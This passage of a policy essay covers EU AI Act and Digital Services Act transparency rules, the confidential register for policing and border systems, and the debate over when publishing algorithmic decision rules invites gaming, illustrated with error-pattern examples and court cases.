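The act also creates a register of high-risk systems, and anyone can read most of it. The European Commission's *Article 49* makes the main exception for systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control. These are registered in a secure section open only to the Commission and certain national authorities, usually data protection regulators.

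The secret entries are shorter than the public ones, even though rivals and criminals can't read them. The secure section is closer to a list of systems that regulators can ask about than a confidential version of the full record. Statewatch's *Annex II* marks the items that entries for these systems can omit, including the description of the data a system uses and how it works. A police force that uses such a system also doesn't have to file summaries of its impact assessments. Regulators can ask for more, but if the police developed the system themselves, the technical documents stay on police premises and only staff with security clearance can read them.

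The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also reduced what companies must disclose publicly about exempt AI systems. For example, a company that sells a tool for sorting job applications may conclude that the tool is exempt from the high-risk rules because it only does minor preparatory work. The company must still register the tool and name the exemption, but it no longer has to publish a short summary of the grounds. Regulators can still request the full assessment. The stated aim of the change was to cut paperwork, and nobody had to show that the summaries would help people cheat.

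### Which duties apply now

The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them a few days before the deadline:

| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation for general-purpose AI models | August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | August 2026 |
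| Logging and other duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The rules that decide which systems are high-risk have been postponed, but the duty to register has not. It is hard to see how regulators could enforce that duty without those rules.

Many systems may never have to keep the required logs. The duties apply to a system already on the market at the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Without such a change, a company could keep using a hiring tool from 2026 indefinitely without keeping the logs. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

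### When publishing a rule invites gaming

These laws mostly give detailed records to regulators and simpler explanations to the people affected. The data scientist Eli Talbert defends that division in *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires*, a June 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review. He distinguishes audit transparency, which shows regulators a system's design, training data and results, from operational transparency, which shows the decision criteria to the people being evaluated. Those people can then adapt to the criteria instead of improving what the criteria are meant to measure.

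Talbert considers operational transparency risky when people have a strong incentive to beat the system, they have the technical ability to work out how their inputs affect its decisions, and what the system measures differs from the outcome it is supposed to achieve. Credit scores meet all three conditions, and an industry has grown up to raise people's scores without making them better borrowers.

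Spam filters also meet the three conditions, which supports the exception in the Digital Services Act. Border checks are a mixed case. A smuggling network that sends fifty couriers can compare which ones the guards stopped, but an asylum seeker who crosses once has nothing to compare. The conditions could justify hiding a system's detailed criteria from smugglers, but they are a weak argument for hiding the system's existence from everybody.

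Talbert accepts that secrecy makes unfair decisions harder to challenge. Under Talbert's proposal, people would still learn that an algorithm was involved and what general types of information it used, and they would have a real way to appeal. Companies would also have to report significant differences in how a system treats groups, but only to regulators. Some people want public disclosure because regulators may fail to act. Talbert replies that this shifts enforcement onto people who aren't accountable for the results, and would rather strengthen the regulators. That is reasonable in the long run, but it doesn't help people treated unfairly before the regulators are strong enough to act.

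### When gaming is an excuse

The law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg (2026) worry about the opposite mistake. An organisation that uses an algorithm to judge people may say it must keep the algorithm secret to stop them gaming it, when the real reason is that the algorithm is cheap, carelessly designed or biased. The organisation would have to pay for improvements, while much of the harm from errors falls on other people.

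Cofone and Strandburg propose looking at the pattern of errors before accepting such a warning. They define a false positive as an undeserved benefit and a false negative as an undeserved refusal. If both are rare, the system is probably hard to game. For example, a charity that hires people who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years can safely publish this rule, because few uncommitted people would volunteer that much. If both are common, the system is too inaccurate to be much worth protecting. In the harder cases between these, a lopsided pattern of errors or large differences between groups should create a presumption in favour of disclosure, which the organisation can try to rebut.

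The first part of this test seems too optimistic for systems that learn from data. Such a system may rely on a signal that is accurate only because nobody knows about it, like early payment of phone bills in the lending example. Its error rates would be low until the operator published the rule. Cofone and Strandburg allow for this with the example of a criminal gang's hideout, which identifies members very well until they learn that the police are watching it. They consider such cases rare, but these cases may be common among models that search thousands of variables for predictors of the outcome.

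### Equal accuracy, different errors

Suppose two systems each judge 1,000 applications for a welfare benefit, half of them from eligible people. Each makes 800 correct decisions, and both operators refuse to publish their rules because they fear applicants would game them.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people refused | 20 | 180 |
| Ineligible people approved | 180 | 20 |
| Correct decisions | 800 | 800 |

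By Cofone and Strandburg's reasoning, A's operator is less convincing than B's. A already approves 180 ineligible people, so its operator doesn't seem very worried about undeserved benefits, while B's operator is clearly trying to avoid them. But B also refuses 180 people who qualify, and its operator should have to explain why, especially if every refusal saves it money.

Publishing B's rule could do more good than harm even if the fear of gaming is credible. Suppose that refusing an eligible person does 10 units of harm, that paying an ineligible one does 2, and that publication would let half of the wrongly refused people correct the mistake, perhaps by supplying a missing document. Publishing B's rule would then help 90 people and prevent 900 units of harm. That gain would disappear only if 450 of the 480 ineligible people B now refuses learned to cheat. Publishing A's rule would help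 only 10 people, and 50 new cheats would cancel the gain. The public would therefore benefit more from seeing B's rule, even though B's operator has the more credible objection.

The error pattern can also mislead. A's 180 undeserved approvals may have gone to people who had already learned to game it, in which case its operator has good reason to be afraid. A regulator could test this by checking whether the number rose over time and whether the successful applications resemble one another.

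Totals can also hide unfairness between groups. COMPAS, an American system for predicting whether defendants would reoffend, had similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants. But it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants wouldn't.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that organisations should publish their error patterns and that doing so poses no legitimate gaming risk. The risk is small but probably not zero. Anyone who learned that A approves 36% of ineligible applicants might decide that a false application was worth a try, just as the two inspected firms cheated when the expected fine was too low. Still, the figures don't show anyone how to cheat, and publishing them would probably do far less harm than publishing the rule.

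The operator also needs to know which decisions were wrong. A lender, for example, never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could have experts review a random sample of refusals, but if it chose the experts, it could choose lenient ones, so somebody independent would need to see the individual cases.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). An automated credit check had led a phone company to refuse a woman a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that the credit company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result. That information is useful for correcting errors, but also for gaming the check. If a company claims that an explanation would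 reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose.

### What a confidential reader needs

A regulator or auditor can replace public scrutiny only if the record is complete. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, reports that platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content it needed to review their decisions in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts between April 2025 and March 2026. A tamper-evident log would not help if nobody supplied the records. The Omnibus provides for fines when companies give the Commission's AI Office incomplete or misleading answers, which should help as long as the office can tell when something is missing.

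People who read the log must also understand it. The Regulatory Review cites the US Census Bureau's research data centres as a successful example. Qualified researchers study sensitive data there in secure rooms, and the underlying data never becomes public. Qualified reviewers are harder to find for AI systems, because reviewing a child-protection algorithm requires knowledge of both machine learning and child protection. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent technical experts, but leaves the number to later budgets.

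Independence is difficult when the company under review pays the reviewer. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. It approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. The Digital Services Act guards against this conflict by requiring vetted researchers to disclose their funding and be free of commercial interests. The yearly audits of large platforms are more exposed to it because the platforms choose and pay the auditors, although the act limits what other work those auditors can do for them.

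A reader who finds a problem in the log needs to be able to act on it in time. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023, partly over researchers' access to public data, and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. The fine shows that the Commission has power, but two years is a long time for a researcher who wants to study an election. The confidential reports on short positions planned in the United States would also arrive too late to stop a squeeze.

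Some countries don't yet have anyone in place to act under the AI Act. Member states had until August 2025 to appoint regulators, but about a year later only five had a confirmed national contact point on the Commission's list, with three more awaiting final approval, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. When the AI Office is in charge, it has up to four months to tell a national regulator whether it will take up a request to act, and an AI agent could make millions of decisions in that time. Logs must be kept for at least six months, but a job applicant who first suspects discrimination eight months after a rejection may find that the employer has legally deleted the evidence.

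Secrecy should have an end date, so that the public can eventually judge both the company and whoever read its log in confidence. The Federal Reserve has such a date for its discount-window loans, but the AI Act sets none for the secure section of its register. A border agency may have good reasons to hide a system it is using, but those reasons are much weaker once it has replaced the system.
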